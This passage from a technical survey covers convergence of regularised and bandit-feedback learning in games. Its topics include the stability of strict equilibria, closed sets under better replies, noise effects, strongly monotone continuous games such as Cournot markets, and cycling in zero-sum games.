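Near (A, A), the opponent chooses A with probability $q$ close to 1, so A earns $2q$ and B earns $1 - q$, a gap of $3q - 1$. As long as $q$ stays above 0.9, A's score gains an average of at least $1.7\gamma_t$ on B's each round. With $\gamma_t = t^{-0.8}$, the step sizes add up to about 15 after 1,000 rounds and 46 after 100,000, and the sum keeps growing. The variance of the accumulated errors is at most a constant times $\sum t^{-1.2}$, which never exceeds 5.6. The noise can therefore shift the score gap by only a finite amount, while the payoff difference widens it without limit.

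One difficulty remains. The payoff gap exists only while the opponent stays near A, so an early run of bad estimates could destroy it. Giannou and colleagues handle this with an energy function that measures the distance from the equilibrium. For exponential weights at (A, A), a player's energy works out as $-\log x_A$, which is zero when the player always intends A. Up to any round, the energy is at most the sum of five terms:

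- the starting energy;
- the accumulated effect of the payoff gap, which is negative near the equilibrium;
- the accumulated noise;
- the accumulated bias from exploration;
- a constant times the sum of $\gamma_t^2$ multiplied by the squared size of the estimates.

We can choose an energy threshold below which A is clearly better for both players. If the steps are small, then with high probability the last three terms each stay below a quarter of the threshold in every round. If the initial energy is also below a quarter of the threshold, the total never reaches the threshold, because the payoff-gap term only subtracts, so play stays in the neighbourhood. Play must also converge to (A, A), because if it stayed away, the payoff-gap term would go to minus infinity, and the energy cannot be negative.

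### Why nothing holds play at a mixed equilibrium

The average payoff from each of a player's actions depends only on what the others do. If the row player's mix drifts away from a mixed equilibrium, its actions still earn equal average payoffs, so it has no incentive to return. The drift changes the column player's payoffs, but the column player's reaction moves play further from the equilibrium in the coordination game and around it in matching pennies.

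The Jacobian from the previous section shows the same thing. For the replicator equation at a fully mixed equilibrium, a player's movement does not respond to small changes in its own strategy, so the Jacobian's diagonal is zero. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal, here zero, so they cannot all have negative real parts.

Giannou and colleagues prove instability more directly, from a single round. Under exponential weights, $\log(x_a/x_b)$ changes by exactly $\gamma_t(\hat v_a - \hat v_b)$. In matching pennies with both players at 1/2, each player's reward is 1 or −1, so it estimates 2 or −2 for the action it took and 0 for the other. With a step size of 0.1, the log-odds change by 0.2 and the probability jumps from 0.50 to 0.55 or 0.45. In the first round, play therefore leaves any neighbourhood of the equilibrium smaller than this jump. Smaller steps do not help,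 because stability requires play to stay inside every neighbourhood, however small. Near a pure strategy, the same change in log-odds is harmless because it raises a probability of 0.001 to only 0.0012.

This argument shows that play cannot stay in a tiny neighbourhood, but it does not show that play moves far away or that it cannot return later as the steps shrink.

The theorem also covers only regularised learning as described here, with a fixed regulariser. *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (2026) varies the regulariser's weight over time. In two-player zero-sum games, strategies then approach equilibrium at a rate of about $t^{-1/4}$, even when the only equilibrium is mixed. The regulariser is a penalty that depends on the player's own strategy, so it can move the strategy toward equilibrium when the payoffs do not.

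Strict equilibria are also robust to small changes in the payoffs. If the reward at (A, A) rises from 2 to 2.1, both pure equilibria stay where they are, while the mixed one shifts from 0.333 to 0.323. *Robust equilibria in continuous games* (Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) extends this connection to continuous actions. It shows that points that remain equilibria under every small change in the payoffs are stable under noisy regularised learning, and that no weaker requirement would be enough.

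### From single points to sets of actions

Matching pennies has no strict equilibrium, so by the theorem it has no stable point. Boone and Mertikopoulos use a criterion from Ritzberger and Weibull to determine which actions still survive. For a set containing some of each player's actions, the span is all mixed strategies that use only those actions. The set is closed under better replies if, at every point of its span, a player who switched to any action outside the set would earn strictly less than before. A single joint action is closed under better replies exactly when it is a strict Nash equilibrium.

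Matching pennies with a third action, sitting out, illustrates the criterion. A player who sits out loses a fixed amount, and an opponent who plays gets 0. If that loss is 2, heads and tails together are closed under better replies, because a player who uses only those two never expects to lose more than 1.

If sitting out gives a payoff of $-0.5$, the set is not closed. A player who is losing 1 would gain by sitting out, though switching sides would gain more. This matters because a learner can move to the smaller improvement first. Suppose play starts near (Heads, Heads), where the column player loses, and the column player initially sits out with probability $10^{-3}$ and shows tails with probability $10^{-15}$. Under exponential weights without noise, each unit of accumulated step size raises the log-odds of sitting out relative to heads by 0.5, and those of tails relative to heads by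 2. After 14 units, the column player sits out about half the time and shows tails less than once in 500 rounds, so play has left the span of heads and tails despite starting very close to it.

Boone and Mertikopoulos proved that the span of a set of actions is stochastically asymptotically stable if and only if the set is closed under better replies. The theorem covers exponential weights with reward-only feedback and does not assume that the game is generic. Ritzberger and Weibull showed that every game has a minimal closed set, one that contains no smaller closed set, so every game has a set whose span is stable. A minimal closed set contains no dominated actions and always includes Nash equilibria that use all of its actions. The theorem does not describe how play moves inside the set.

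Cauvin and colleagues found a gap in Boone and Mertikopoulos's proof for sets larger than a single joint action, which does not affect strict equilibria. The proof covers play that starts where every action outside the set has a much lower score than every action inside it. Suppose the set contains A and B but not C, and a player chooses A almost always and B and C with equal, small probabilities. The player's strategy is close to the span, but B and C have equal scores, so the proof does not cover this starting point. It does establish convergence, with high probability, from a smaller open region of starting points. Cauvin and colleagues prove the full equivalence in continuous time, using an energy that, for exponential weights, depends only on the probability of C in this example.

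The speed of convergence depends on the regulariser. Besides exponential weights, common choices are a quadratic penalty, which amounts to projecting the scores onto the set of mixed strategies, and a square-root penalty, used in an algorithm called Tsallis-INF. With two actions, a given gap between the scores leaves the following intended probability on the worse one:

| Score gap | Exponential weights | Square-root penalty | Quadratic penalty |
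|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.080 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.028 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.000000002 | 0.0083 | 0 |

Near a closed set, the score gap grows in proportion to the accumulated step size $\tau_t = \gamma_1 + \dots + \gamma_t$. The distance from the span therefore shrinks like $e^{-c\tau_t}$ under exponential weights and like $1/\tau_t^2$ under the square-root penalty. It reaches zero after finitely many rounds under the quadratic penalty. Players still explore, so their actual play approaches the set only as fast as exploration fades.

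Boone and Mertikopoulos allow constant steps, with which exponential weights converges at a geometric rate. Constant steps usually leave play hovering around a stable point, but at a strict equilibrium the scores have no finite limit for noise to keep them fluctuating around. With constant steps and exploration of $t^{-q}$, the score gap grows like $t$ and the accumulated errors grow at most about as fast as $t^{1/2+q}$, so the gap outgrows the errors whenever $q$ is below 1/2.

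The results above apply only to play that starts near the set. Boone and Mertikopoulos also prove a weaker result that holds with probability one from every starting point. For any deviation by a player, the limit set of play contains a point where that deviation does not raise the player's payoff. If play converges to a single point, that point must therefore be a Nash equilibrium. Players who seek the highest reward in this way cannot converge to a non-Nash point, whereas the two transmitters that follow a target can. The result excludes little when the limit set is larger. In the four-action game described earlier, for example, the dominated actions B and D together meet the condition. With reward-only feedback, the proof also requires exploration to fade more slowly than the square root of the step size. A step size of $t^{-0.8}$ with an exploration rate of $t^{-0.4}$ just misses this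 requirement, because the two sides are equal.

### Noise drives players towards pure strategies

Cauvin and colleagues study play from any starting point, in a continuous-time model where the scores follow

$$dY_{ia} = v_{ia}(x)\,dt + \sigma\,dW_{ia}.$$

Here $v_{ia}(x)$ is the average payoff of action $a$, as before, and $W_{ia}$ is a Brownian motion, a continuous random walk whose variance grows in proportion to time. The full model also allows the noise to depend on the strategies or be correlated across actions and players. Players receive a noisy signal about every action, which is more than bandit feedback provides, and their step size does not shrink.

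In any game and at any noise level, each player's strategy comes arbitrarily close to a pure strategy in finite time, with probability one. For example, when a player has two actions and plays each with probability above 0.1, the log-odds are between −2.2 and 2.2. The log-odds follow a random walk plus a bounded drift, so they leave any bounded interval in finite time. When all payoffs are equal and $\sigma = 1$, a player who starts at 1/2 takes 2.4 units of time on average to reach a probability of 0.9 for one of its actions, and 10.6 units to reach 0.99. The paper's general bound is far looser. For exponential weights, it grows exponentially in $1/\delta^2$, where $\delta$ is the distance from the pure strategy, so it shows that the time is finite but doesn't give a good estimate of it.

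Play therefore cannot converge to a mixed strategy, because every player keeps returning to strategies that are nearly pure. It also cannot converge to a pure joint action that is not a Nash equilibrium, because some player would then have a better action, whose score would rise relative to the current action's in proportion to $t$, while the noise grows only about as fast as $\sqrt{t}$. The only possible limits are pure Nash equilibria, and only the strict ones are stable. The paper illustrates this with an entry deterrence game, in which about half of the starting points lead to non-pure states without noise, but none do with any amount of noise.

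The proofs also show roughly how much noise a strict equilibrium can withstand. Suppose both players in the coordination game use exponential weights and start with a probability of at most 0.25 per cent on B. As long as neither player's probability of B exceeds 5 per cent, B earns at least 1.75 less than a player's overall average. The chance that either probability ever exceeds 5 per cent is then at most $2e^{-5.25/\sigma^2}$. This bound is about 1 per cent for $\sigma = 1$ but 54 per cent for $\sigma = 2$, where the players would have to start much closer to (A, A) for it to be useful.

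As mentioned earlier, noise pushes play outward on average in zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium. To see how fast, take matching pennies under exponential weights. Let $x$ and $y$ be the two players' probabilities of heads, and let

$$H = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\big[4x(1-x)\big] - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\big[4y(1-y)\big].$$

$H$ is zero at the equilibrium and goes to infinity at the edge of the strategy space. Without noise it stays constant, which is why play circles. As a function of the scores it is convex, so a random shock that is equally likely to go either way raises it on average:

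$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}[H] = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[x(1-x) + y(1-y)\big].$$

The rate is $0.5\sigma^2$ at the equilibrium and only about $0.02\sigma^2$ when both probabilities are 0.99. Cauvin and colleagues prove that the average of $H$ goes to infinity in this game and in harmonic games, a wider class in which players' interests conflict in a similar way.

An average that goes to infinity does not imply that every path ends up at the edge. Cauvin and colleagues illustrate this with games in which all payoffs are zero and each player has two actions. With two players, the log-odds form a two-dimensional random walk, which keeps returning to the middle although the average time to return is infinite. With three players, the walk is three-dimensional and eventually leaves every region in the interior for good. Harmonic games have no closed set smaller than the whole game, so no smaller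 group of actions stably attracts play.

Cauvin and colleagues conjecture that if the learning rate shrinks to zero over time, the result on closed sets still holds but play no longer drifts to the edge, and in harmonic games it settles at some constant distance from the centre. This is plausible because each round's outward push is of order $\gamma_t^2$ times the error variance, and the step-size conditions of Giannou and colleagues make the sum of these pushes finite. Cauvin and colleagues leave the question open for constant steps in discrete time. *Multi-agent learning under uncertainty* (2025) treats continuous actions in both continuous and discrete time. With continuous actions, the outward drift persists in strongly monotone games, but the players' payoff gradients partly counteract it.

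### When noise enters the model differently

Two older models add noise to the replicator equation in other ways, and their predictions are very different. Fudenberg and Harris modelled populations whose reproduction rates fluctuate, known as aggregate shocks. Foster and Young modelled individuals who copy one another. Without noise, both models and exponential weights reduce to the same equation. Cauvin and colleagues compare them when all payoffs are zero, so that only the noise acts. For a player with actions A and B, whose noise levels are $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$, the log-odds of A drift as follows:

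| Model | Drift of the log-odds of A | Long-run effect |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from noisy payoffs | 0 | Neither action has an advantage |
| Aggregate shocks | $\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_B^2 - \sigma_A^2)$ | The less noisy action takes over |
| Imitation, equal noise $\sigma$ | $\sigma^2(x_A - x_B)$ | An action that is far enough ahead tends to take over |

Aggregate shocks cause a drift because random growth factors multiply, and a typical product of such factors is smaller than the average product. Under imitation, the drift is towards whichever action is already more common.

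These terms can stabilise outcomes that no player would want. In the cell (A, B) of the coordination game, the row player would gain 1 by switching and the column player would gain 2. Under imitation, noise pulls each player towards its current action with strength of about $\sigma^2$, so the cell becomes stable once $\sigma^2$ exceeds 2. Under aggregate shocks, it becomes stable if the variance of the better reply exceeds that of the current action by more than 2 for the row player and by more than 4 for the column player. When players learn from noisy payoffs, no amount of noise makes (A, B) stable.

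## Continuous actions: when learning from rewards reaches a Nash equilibrium

In a finite game, a player's average reward is linear in its own probabilities, so nothing pulls the player back to a mixed equilibrium. With continuous actions, a player's reward can be a curved function of its own action, as when a firm that produces more lowers the price of everything it sells. This curvature can keep play at an equilibrium in the interior of the action set, even when rewards are noisy.

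The standard example is a market in which firms choose how much to produce, known as Cournot competition. Firm $i$ produces $x_i$, between 0 and 2, and earns

$$u_i(x) = x_i\,(1 - X), \qquad X = x_1 + \dots + x_N,$$

where $1 - X$ is the price minus the cost of making one unit. With two firms, the slope of firm 1's reward in its own output is $1 - 2x_1 - x_2$. The only Nash equilibrium is at an output of 1/3 each, where both slopes are zero and each firm earns 1/9. The firms would earn more, 1/8 each, by producing 1/4 each, but either one could then gain by producing more.

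### Monotone games

Let $v_i(x)$ be the slope of player $i$'s reward in its own action and $v(x)$ the list of all these slopes. For every pair of different joint actions $x$ and $x'$, the three standard conditions are:

$$\langle v(x') - v(x),\, x' - x\rangle \;\begin{cases} \le 0 & \text{monotone} \\ < 0 & \text{strictly monotone} \\ \le -\beta\,\|x' - x\|^2 \text{ for some } \beta > 0 & \text{strongly monotone}\end{cases}$$

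The brackets mean multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. Suppose two groups of players start from $x$ and $x'$, and each group follows its slopes. Away from the edges of the action set, the left-hand side is the rate at which half the squared distance between the groups changes.

In the two-firm market, let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the differences in output. The left-hand side is

$$-2d_1^2 - 2d_1d_2 - 2d_2^2 = -(d_1^2 + d_2^2) - (d_1 + d_2)^2,$$

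so the market is strongly monotone with $\beta = 1$. The same number comes from the Jacobian $\begin{pmatrix} -2 & -1 \\ -1 & -2\end{pmatrix}$, whose eigenvalues are −1 and −3. The weaker pull acts when one firm produces too much and the other too little by the same amount, because total output and the price are then unchanged. With $N$ firms the eigenvalues are −1 and $-(N+1)$, so $\beta$ is still 1.

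When the Jacobian is not symmetric, the test applies to the average of the matrix and its transpose, and it is stricter than the eigenvalue test for local stability. Take two players with slopes $-x_1 + 4x_2$ and $-x_2$. Both eigenvalues are −1, so (0, 0) is asymptotically stable. But at (1, 1) the first player moves away at speed 3 while the second approaches at speed 1, and the distance grows. Bravo and colleagues therefore allow a positive weight on each player's term. With weights 1 and 5 the sum becomes $-(d_1 - 2d_2)^2 - d_2^2$, and the game passes as strictly monotone. (They call such games simply "monotone".)

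### Variational stability

To prove convergence, it is enough to compare play with the equilibrium $x^*$ instead of comparing every pair of joint actions. The equilibrium is variationally stable if

$$\langle v(x),\, x - x^*\rangle \le 0,$$

and strongly so if the right-hand side is $-\nu\|x - x^*\|^2$ for some $\nu > 0$. The condition is global if it holds for every joint action and local if it holds only near $x^*$. Every equilibrium of a monotone game satisfies it globally.

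The converse is false. The two transmitters from the first section are a counterexample if they seek the highest reward instead of a target. Their rewards are $x_1/(1 + x_2/2)$ and $x_2/(1 + x_1/2)$. The game is not monotone, because if one transmitter raises its power and the other lowers it, the first one's slope rises and the second one's falls. Yet each slope is always at least 1/6, so both transmitters keep moving towards full power, and a short calculation gives strong variational stability with $\nu = 1/60$. Tatarenko and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Convergence Rate of Learning a Strongly Variationally Stable Equilibrium*, give a three-player example with an equilibrium in the interior. They also point out the condition's drawback, that checking it requires knowing something about the equilibrium.

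### The algorithm

In the method of Bravo and colleagues, each player keeps a base action and repeats five steps.

1. Draw a random direction and play the base action displaced by $r_t$ in that direction, after a small shift inwards if the base action is near the edge.
2. Observe the reward.
3. Form the one-point estimate of the slope described earlier.
4. Move the base action by $\gamma_t$ times the estimate. If the result is outside the action set, replace it with the nearest allowed action.
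5. Reduce $\gamma_t$ and $r_t$.

Suppose both firms have a base output of 0.2, with $r = 0.1$ and a step size of 0.05. Firm 1 draws a plus and firm 2 draws a minus, so they produce 0.3 and 0.1. They earn 0.18 and 0.06 but measure 0.20 and 0.05 because of noise. Their slope estimates are 2.0 and −0.5, although both true slopes are 0.4, and their base outputs become 0.30 and 0.175.

The fourth step is a special case of a mirror step, which chooses the new action $x'$ to maximise

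$$\gamma_t\langle \hat v_t, x'\rangle - D(x', x), \qquad D(p, x) = h(p) - h(x) - \langle\nabla h(x), p - x\rangle.$$

Here $\hat v_t$ is the slope estimate, $h$ is a regulariser as in the previous section, and the Bregman divergence $D$ replaces distance. When $h(x) = \tfrac12\|x\|^2$, $D$ is half the squared distance and the mirror step is the projection in step 4.

### Why the distance shrinks

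Let $D_t$ be half the squared distance from the players' base actions $X_t$ to the equilibrium. Projection onto the action set never takes a point further from the equilibrium, so expanding the square gives

$$D_{t+1} \le D_t + \gamma_t\langle v(X_t), X_t - x^*\rangle + \gamma_t\langle b_t, X_t - x^*\rangle + \gamma_t\langle Z_t, X_t - x^*\rangle + \tfrac12\gamma_t^2\|\hat v_t\|^2.$$

The second term on the right is the pull towards the equilibrium and is negative in a strictly monotone game. The third comes from the bias $b_t$ of the estimate and is at most a constant times $\gamma_t r_t$. The fourth comes from the noise $Z_t$ and is zero on average. The last is on average at most a constant times $\gamma_t^2/r_t^2$.

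Under the step-size conditions given earlier, the bias and variance terms have a finite sum. A theorem on random sequences of this kind then implies that $D_t$ converges with probability one. As at a strict equilibrium in a finite game, the limit must be zero, because the accumulated pull would go to minus infinity if play stayed away from the equilibrium. Play therefore converges to the equilibrium with probability one from any starting point.

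Bravo and colleagues assume that players observe their rewards exactly, but their proof also works when the rewards are noisy, because measurement error with bounded variance changes neither the bias nor the order of the last term.

### How fast play converges

In a strongly monotone game the pull is at least $2\beta\gamma_t D_t$, so it is proportional to the squared distance. Taking averages gives

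$$\mathbb{E}[D_{t+1}] \le (1 - 2\beta\gamma_t)\,\mathbb{E}[D_t] + B\gamma_t r_t + C\,\frac{\gamma_t^2}{r_t^2}$$

for some constants $B$ and $C$. With steps proportional to $1/t$, the squared distance ends up of order $r_t + 1/(t\,r_t^2)$. The best choice is $r_t = t^{-1/3}$, which gives Bravo and colleagues' bound of order $t^{-1/3}$ on the expected squared distance. The typical distance is the square root of that, $t^{-1/6}$.

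This calculation overstates the effect of the bias, because it multiplies the bias by the distance to the equilibrium and treats that distance as constant although it shrinks. *Improved Rates for Derivative Free Gradient Play in Strongly Monotone Games* (Drusvyatskiy, Fazel and Ratliff, 2021) avoids this problem by analyzing a slightly smoothed game, for which the one-point estimate is unbiased. The smoothed game's equilibrium is at most a constant times $r$ from the true one. Players approach the smoothed equilibrium as they would with unbiased estimates, and the gap between the two equilibria adds only order $r^2$ to the squared distance from the true one. The total is of order $r^2 + 1/(t\,r^2)$, which is smallest when the displacement $r$ is of order $t^{-1/4}$, so the squared distance falls as $t^{-1/2}$.

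In the output market, the rewards are quadratic, so the estimates are unbiased away from the edges. The trade-off is still the same, because the firms produce amounts that differ from their base outputs by $r$.

In *Doubly Optimal No-Regret Online Learning in Strongly Monotone Games with Bandit Feedback*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2021) reached the same rate, up to logarithmic factors, with a different algorithm. It uses a barrier, a function that goes to infinity at the edge of the action set, and the barrier's curvature limits how far from its current action a player may test. For outputs between 0 and 2, one barrier is $-\log x - \log(2 - x)$. A firm at 0.05 then tests less than 0.05 away, so it never needs a negative output, while a firm at 1 may test up to 0.71 away in early rounds. However, each update requires solving a small optimisation problem instead of a simple projection. Lin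 and colleagues do not need the game's Jacobian to change smoothly, which Drusvyatskiy and colleagues' proof assumes.

No algorithm that receives one reward per round can improve on the $t^{-1/2}$ rate by more than logarithmic factors. Shamir proved this limit in 2013 for a single player with a smooth, strongly concave reward, and this single-player problem is a special case of a strongly monotone game.

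| Result | What players observe each round | Expected squared distance | Extra rounds for a tenth of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bravo and colleagues | One reward | $t^{-1/3}$ | 1,000,000 times as many |
| Drusvyatskiy and colleagues; Lin and colleagues; Tatarenko and Kamgarpour | One reward | $t^{-1/2}$ | 10,000 times |
| Tatarenko and Kamgarpour | Two exact rewards | $t^{-1}$ | 100 times |
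| Bravo and colleagues, for comparison | A noisy slope | $t^{-1}$ | 100 times |

Tatarenko and Kamgarpour obtain their rates under global strong variational stability, without assuming monotonicity. Their theorem allows players to test actions outside the action set, which a real firm could not do. In the two-reward version, all players also play their base actions together, as in the two-round method described earlier. Noisy rewards remove this version's advantage for the same reason.

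The bounds differ more in how they depend on the size of the game than in their exponents. Let $d$ be the total number of action coordinates across all players. Lin and colleagues and Tatarenko and Kamgarpour give one-reward bounds on the squared distance that grow in proportion to $d$, so the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy grows as $d^2$. Drusvyatskiy and colleagues also state $d^2$, but their full formula has another factor of about $N^3$ for $N$ players. Going from two firms to ten multiplies the required number of rounds by 25 under the first two bounds and by about 3,000 under the third. These are upper bounds, so actual play may be faster.

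Steps of $c/t$ achieve these rates only if $c$ is large enough compared with $1/\beta$, and a player who sees only its own reward does not know $\beta$. In the output market with $c = 0.1$, the squared distance can fall as slowly as $t^{-0.2}$ even without noise. Steps that shrink a little more slowly avoid this problem. With steps of $t^{-0.9}$ and the displacement adjusted to match, the squared distance falls as $t^{-0.45}$ for any $\beta$.

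Shared constraints, such as a cap on total output, also slow learning. The usual method gives the constraint a Lagrange multiplier and adds a player who chooses it, with a reward linear in that choice. The extended game is not strongly monotone, even if the original was. *Convergence Rate of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Learning in Strongly Monotone Games* (2025) adds a penalty to handle this and proves rates slightly slower than $t^{-1/4}$ with one reward per round and $t^{-1/2}$ with two.

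### Games that are only monotone

*Multi-agent learning under uncertainty* describes merely monotone games as hybrids, with a pull towards equilibrium in some directions and none in others. In an example from Tatarenko and Kamgarpour's 2020 paper, two players choose actions between −1 and 1 and receive rewards $-a_1a_2 - \tfrac12 a_i^2$. The slope of each player's reward in their own action is $-(a_1 + a_2)$, so every point on the line $a_1 = -a_2$ is an equilibrium. Because the slopes are equal, both players move by the same amount on average, and the difference between their actions stays the same on average. Starting from (0.8, 0.2), they reach (0.3, −0.3) without noise and a random point on the line with noise. In matching pennies there is no pull in any direction, and play circles the equilibrium.

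The remedy is to make the game strongly monotone by a small amount. Each player subtracts $\varepsilon_t x_i$ from its slope estimate, which acts as a small penalty on large actions. The pull is then at least $\varepsilon_t$ in every direction, so $\varepsilon_t$ replaces $\beta$ in the proof. But the penalty moves the equilibrium. In matching pennies, where each player's action is its probability of playing heads, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ moves it from (0.5, 0.5) to about (0.512, 0.487). The penalty therefore has to shrink to zero, but slowly enough that $\sum\gamma_t\varepsilon_t$ is still infinite.

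Tatarenko and Kamgarpour prove that the players' base actions then converge with probability one to the equilibrium closest to the origin, which is (0, 0) in their example. One of their schedules has steps of $t^{-0.76}$, displacements of $t^{-0.25}$ and a penalty of $t^{-0.14}$. The penalty takes about 14 million rounds to fall to 0.1. If the limiting equilibrium is in the interior, the penalty can fade as $t^{-0.23}$, which reaches 0.1 in about 22,000 rounds.

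They give no rate of convergence, and *Convergence Rate of Payoff-based Generalized Nash Equilibrium Learning* (2024) notes that no general rate is possible for the distance to equilibrium. For example, suppose a single player has reward $-x^{20}$. The reward is so flat near the best action, 0, that even with exact slopes and no noise, the distance falls only as $\tau^{-1/18}$, where $\tau$ is the sum of the step sizes so far. Convergence is even slower for higher even powers.

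A rate for all monotone games must therefore measure something other than distance. Dong, Wang and Yu (2024) report a rate of $t^{-1/4}$ in *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Monotone Games under Bandit Feedback*, measured by a Bregman divergence built from a convex function $p$. Each player's reward must stay concave in that player's own action when a small multiple of $p$ is added to it. For the reward $-x^{20}$, $p$ can be $x^{20}$. The divergence is then $19x^{20}$, so the bound on the distance itself is only $t^{-1/80}$.

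The stated conditions are too weak for this result. The proof requires the players' slopes to remain jointly monotone after adding $p$, and concavity in each player's own action does not ensure that. In the game with a line of equilibria, $p = \tfrac12 a^2$ meets the stated condition, so the theorem would imply that play converges to every point on the line at once, which is impossible. The rate is justified only for games where the slopes do remain jointly monotone.

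No useful $p$ exists when rewards are linear in a player's own action, so Dong and colleagues add a penalty instead. They obtain a $t^{-1/6}$ bound on $-\langle v(x), x - x^*\rangle$, which measures the pull towards equilibrium. In matching pennies this quantity is zero at every joint action, so the bound does not show that play approaches the equilibrium.

*Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (October 2026) still cites Dong and colleagues for monotone games. The sharper recent rates are for two-player zero-sum games. For these, *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* (2026) gives the best possible rates as $t^{-1/3}$ on average and $t^{-1/4}$ with high probability.

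### Which games qualify

Lin and colleagues show that several standard economic models are strongly monotone. Output markets with linear demand qualify however many firms there are. Price competition between retailers qualifies if each product's price affects its own demand more than all other prices combined, which is plausible unless the products are nearly identical. Kelly auctions, in which bidders share a resource such as bandwidth in proportion to their bids, also qualify.

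Learning can be slow even in a strongly monotone game, because $\beta$ may be tiny. For a Kelly auction of one unit, Lin and colleagues' formula gives $\beta = e/(e + B)^3$, where $B$ is the bidders' total budget and $e$ is a constant in the sharing rule that acts as an entry barrier. With $e = 1$ and ten bidders with budgets of 10 each, $\beta$ is about one in a million. Such a small $\beta$ doesn't change the exponent of the convergence rate, but it makes the constant in front very large.

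Some games outside these classes are ordinal potential games, in which a single function rises whenever one player's change of action raises that player's reward and falls whenever the change lowers it. *Learning in Continuous Games from Pairwise Preference Feedback* (2026) proves that, under some smoothness conditions, players in such games converge to Nash equilibria with probability one even if they learn only which of two nearby actions is better. But the two actions must be compared with the other players' actions held fixed, which players who see one reward per round cannot arrange on their own.

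A small change to the output market can break monotonicity. Suppose that larger firms produce more cheaply, so that each firm earns an extra $\tfrac34 x_i^2$. Each reward is still concave in the firm's own output, and the slopes are now $1 - \tfrac12x_i - x_j$. The firms are in equilibrium when each produces 2/3, but the Jacobian's eigenvalues are −1.5 and +0.5. If one firm produces slightly more, the other's best response is to produce less, which leads the first to produce even more. Noise therefore drives the firms away from the symmetric equilibrium, towards (2, 0) or (0, 2), where one firm has the whole market.

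Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, and both are strongly variationally stable, but only locally. Near (2, 0), the condition holds with $\nu = 1/2$ as long as firm 1 produces at least 1.5. As with the two strict equilibria of the coordination game, the starting point and the noise in the early rounds determine which firm ends up with the market.

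## Zero-sum games: why play cycles and what it costs to stop it

The two firms could end up at either of two equilibria with very different profits. In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria give a player the same average reward, but regularised learners often fail to settle at any of them, as in matching pennies. Changing the learning rule can make the current strategies converge, but when each player sees only one noisy reward per round, they converge more slowly than the average strategies do.

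### The cycle in matching pennies

Let $x$ and $y$ be the row and column players' probabilities of heads. The row player earns $2y-1$ on average from heads and $1-2y$ from tails, so heads is ahead by $4y-2$. For the column player, who wants the coins to differ, heads is ahead by $2-4x$. Under exponential weights in continuous time, the players' log-odds of heads change at exactly these rates:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{x}{1-x} = 4y-2, \qquad \frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{y}{1-y} = 2-4x.$$

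Suppose play starts at (0.8, 0.5). The row player shows heads too often, so the column player shifts towards tails. The row player follows, and play passes through (0.5, 0.2) and then (0.2, 0.5). Now the column player shifts back towards heads, and play returns through (0.5, 0.8) to its starting point.

The loop closes because the quantity $H$ from the section on finite actions stays constant. It is the sum of $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log[4x(1-x)]$ for the row player and the same expression in $y$ for the column player. The row player's term changes at rate $(1-2x)(1-2y)$ and the column player's at minus that rate, so by this measure one player moves away from 1/2 exactly as fast as the other approaches it. At all four points above, $H$ is about 0.22.

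In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos and colleagues give the general version for zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium $x^*$. If $Y_i$ is player $i$'s list of scores and $h_i$ its regulariser, the conserved quantity is

$$G(Y) = \sum_i \Big[\max_{x_i}\big\{\langle Y_i, x_i\rangle - h_i(x_i)\big\} - \langle Y_i, x_i^*\rangle\Big].$$

For exponential weights in matching pennies, this is $H$ plus a constant.

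With more than two actions, a constant $G$ does not force play into a closed loop, so the proof also uses conservation of volume. A player's payoffs depend only on the opponent's strategy, so the rate at which its scores change does not depend on its own scores. As a result, any set of starting points keeps its volume as it moves through the space of score differences. Because $G$ is constant, the set also stays in a bounded region, so it must eventually overlap its earlier positions, and almost every path therefore returns close to its starting point. The players may use different regularisers, and the result extends to networks of players in which each pair of neighbours plays a zero-sum game.

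If there is no fully mixed equilibrium, $G$ falls until the players almost never play the actions that no equilibrium uses. Play then wanders among mixtures of the remaining actions. It can converge only if the game has a single equilibrium and that equilibrium is pure.

### Discrete steps spiral outward

In discrete rounds with step size $\gamma$ and exact payoffs, each step follows a tangent to the loop. Since $H$ is convex in the log-odds, the step raises $H$, as random shocks do on average. Near the equilibrium, each round multiplies the distance from it by $\sqrt{1+\gamma^2}$, so with $\gamma = 0.1$ the distance doubles in about 140 rounds.

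The averages still approach the equilibrium, as one can see by adding up the row player's updates. If $a(t)$ is its log-odds in round $t$, then

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} y(t) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a(T+1) - a(1)}{4\gamma T}.$$

The column player's average is therefore close to 1/2 as long as the row player's log-odds grow more slowly than $T$. For large loops, each loop takes about $4H/\gamma$ rounds and raises $H$ by about $4\gamma$, so the log-odds grow in proportion to $\gamma\sqrt{T}$. With $\gamma = 0.1$, they swing between roughly −28 and 28 after 10,000 rounds. At these extremes, the row player shows one side with near certainty, but the column player's average is still within 0.007 of 1/2.

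The usual measure of error in zero-sum games is the gap, which is the total of what each player could gain by changing strategy alone. It is zero only at an equilibrium. In matching pennies the gap is $|2x-1| + |2y-1|$, and in this example it stays between about 1 and 2 even after 10,000 rounds.

### Repairs when players see every payoff

One way to stop the spiral is optimism, in which the player counts its latest payoff vector twice when computing its scores, to anticipate the opponent's next move. Near the equilibrium of matching pennies, each round then multiplies the distance to equilibrium by about $1 - \gamma^2/2$, instead of about $1 + \gamma^2/2$ under the ordinary rule. Cai and colleagues review the known rates. Optimistic gradient steps reduce the gap as $T^{-1/2}$, and accelerated versions reach $T^{-1}$, the best possible rate for methods that use only gradients. Optimistic exponential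 weights also converge, but arbitrarily slowly in some games, so no rate holds for all games. According to *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026), it remains open whether any rule can achieve a geometric rate that depends only on the size of the game.

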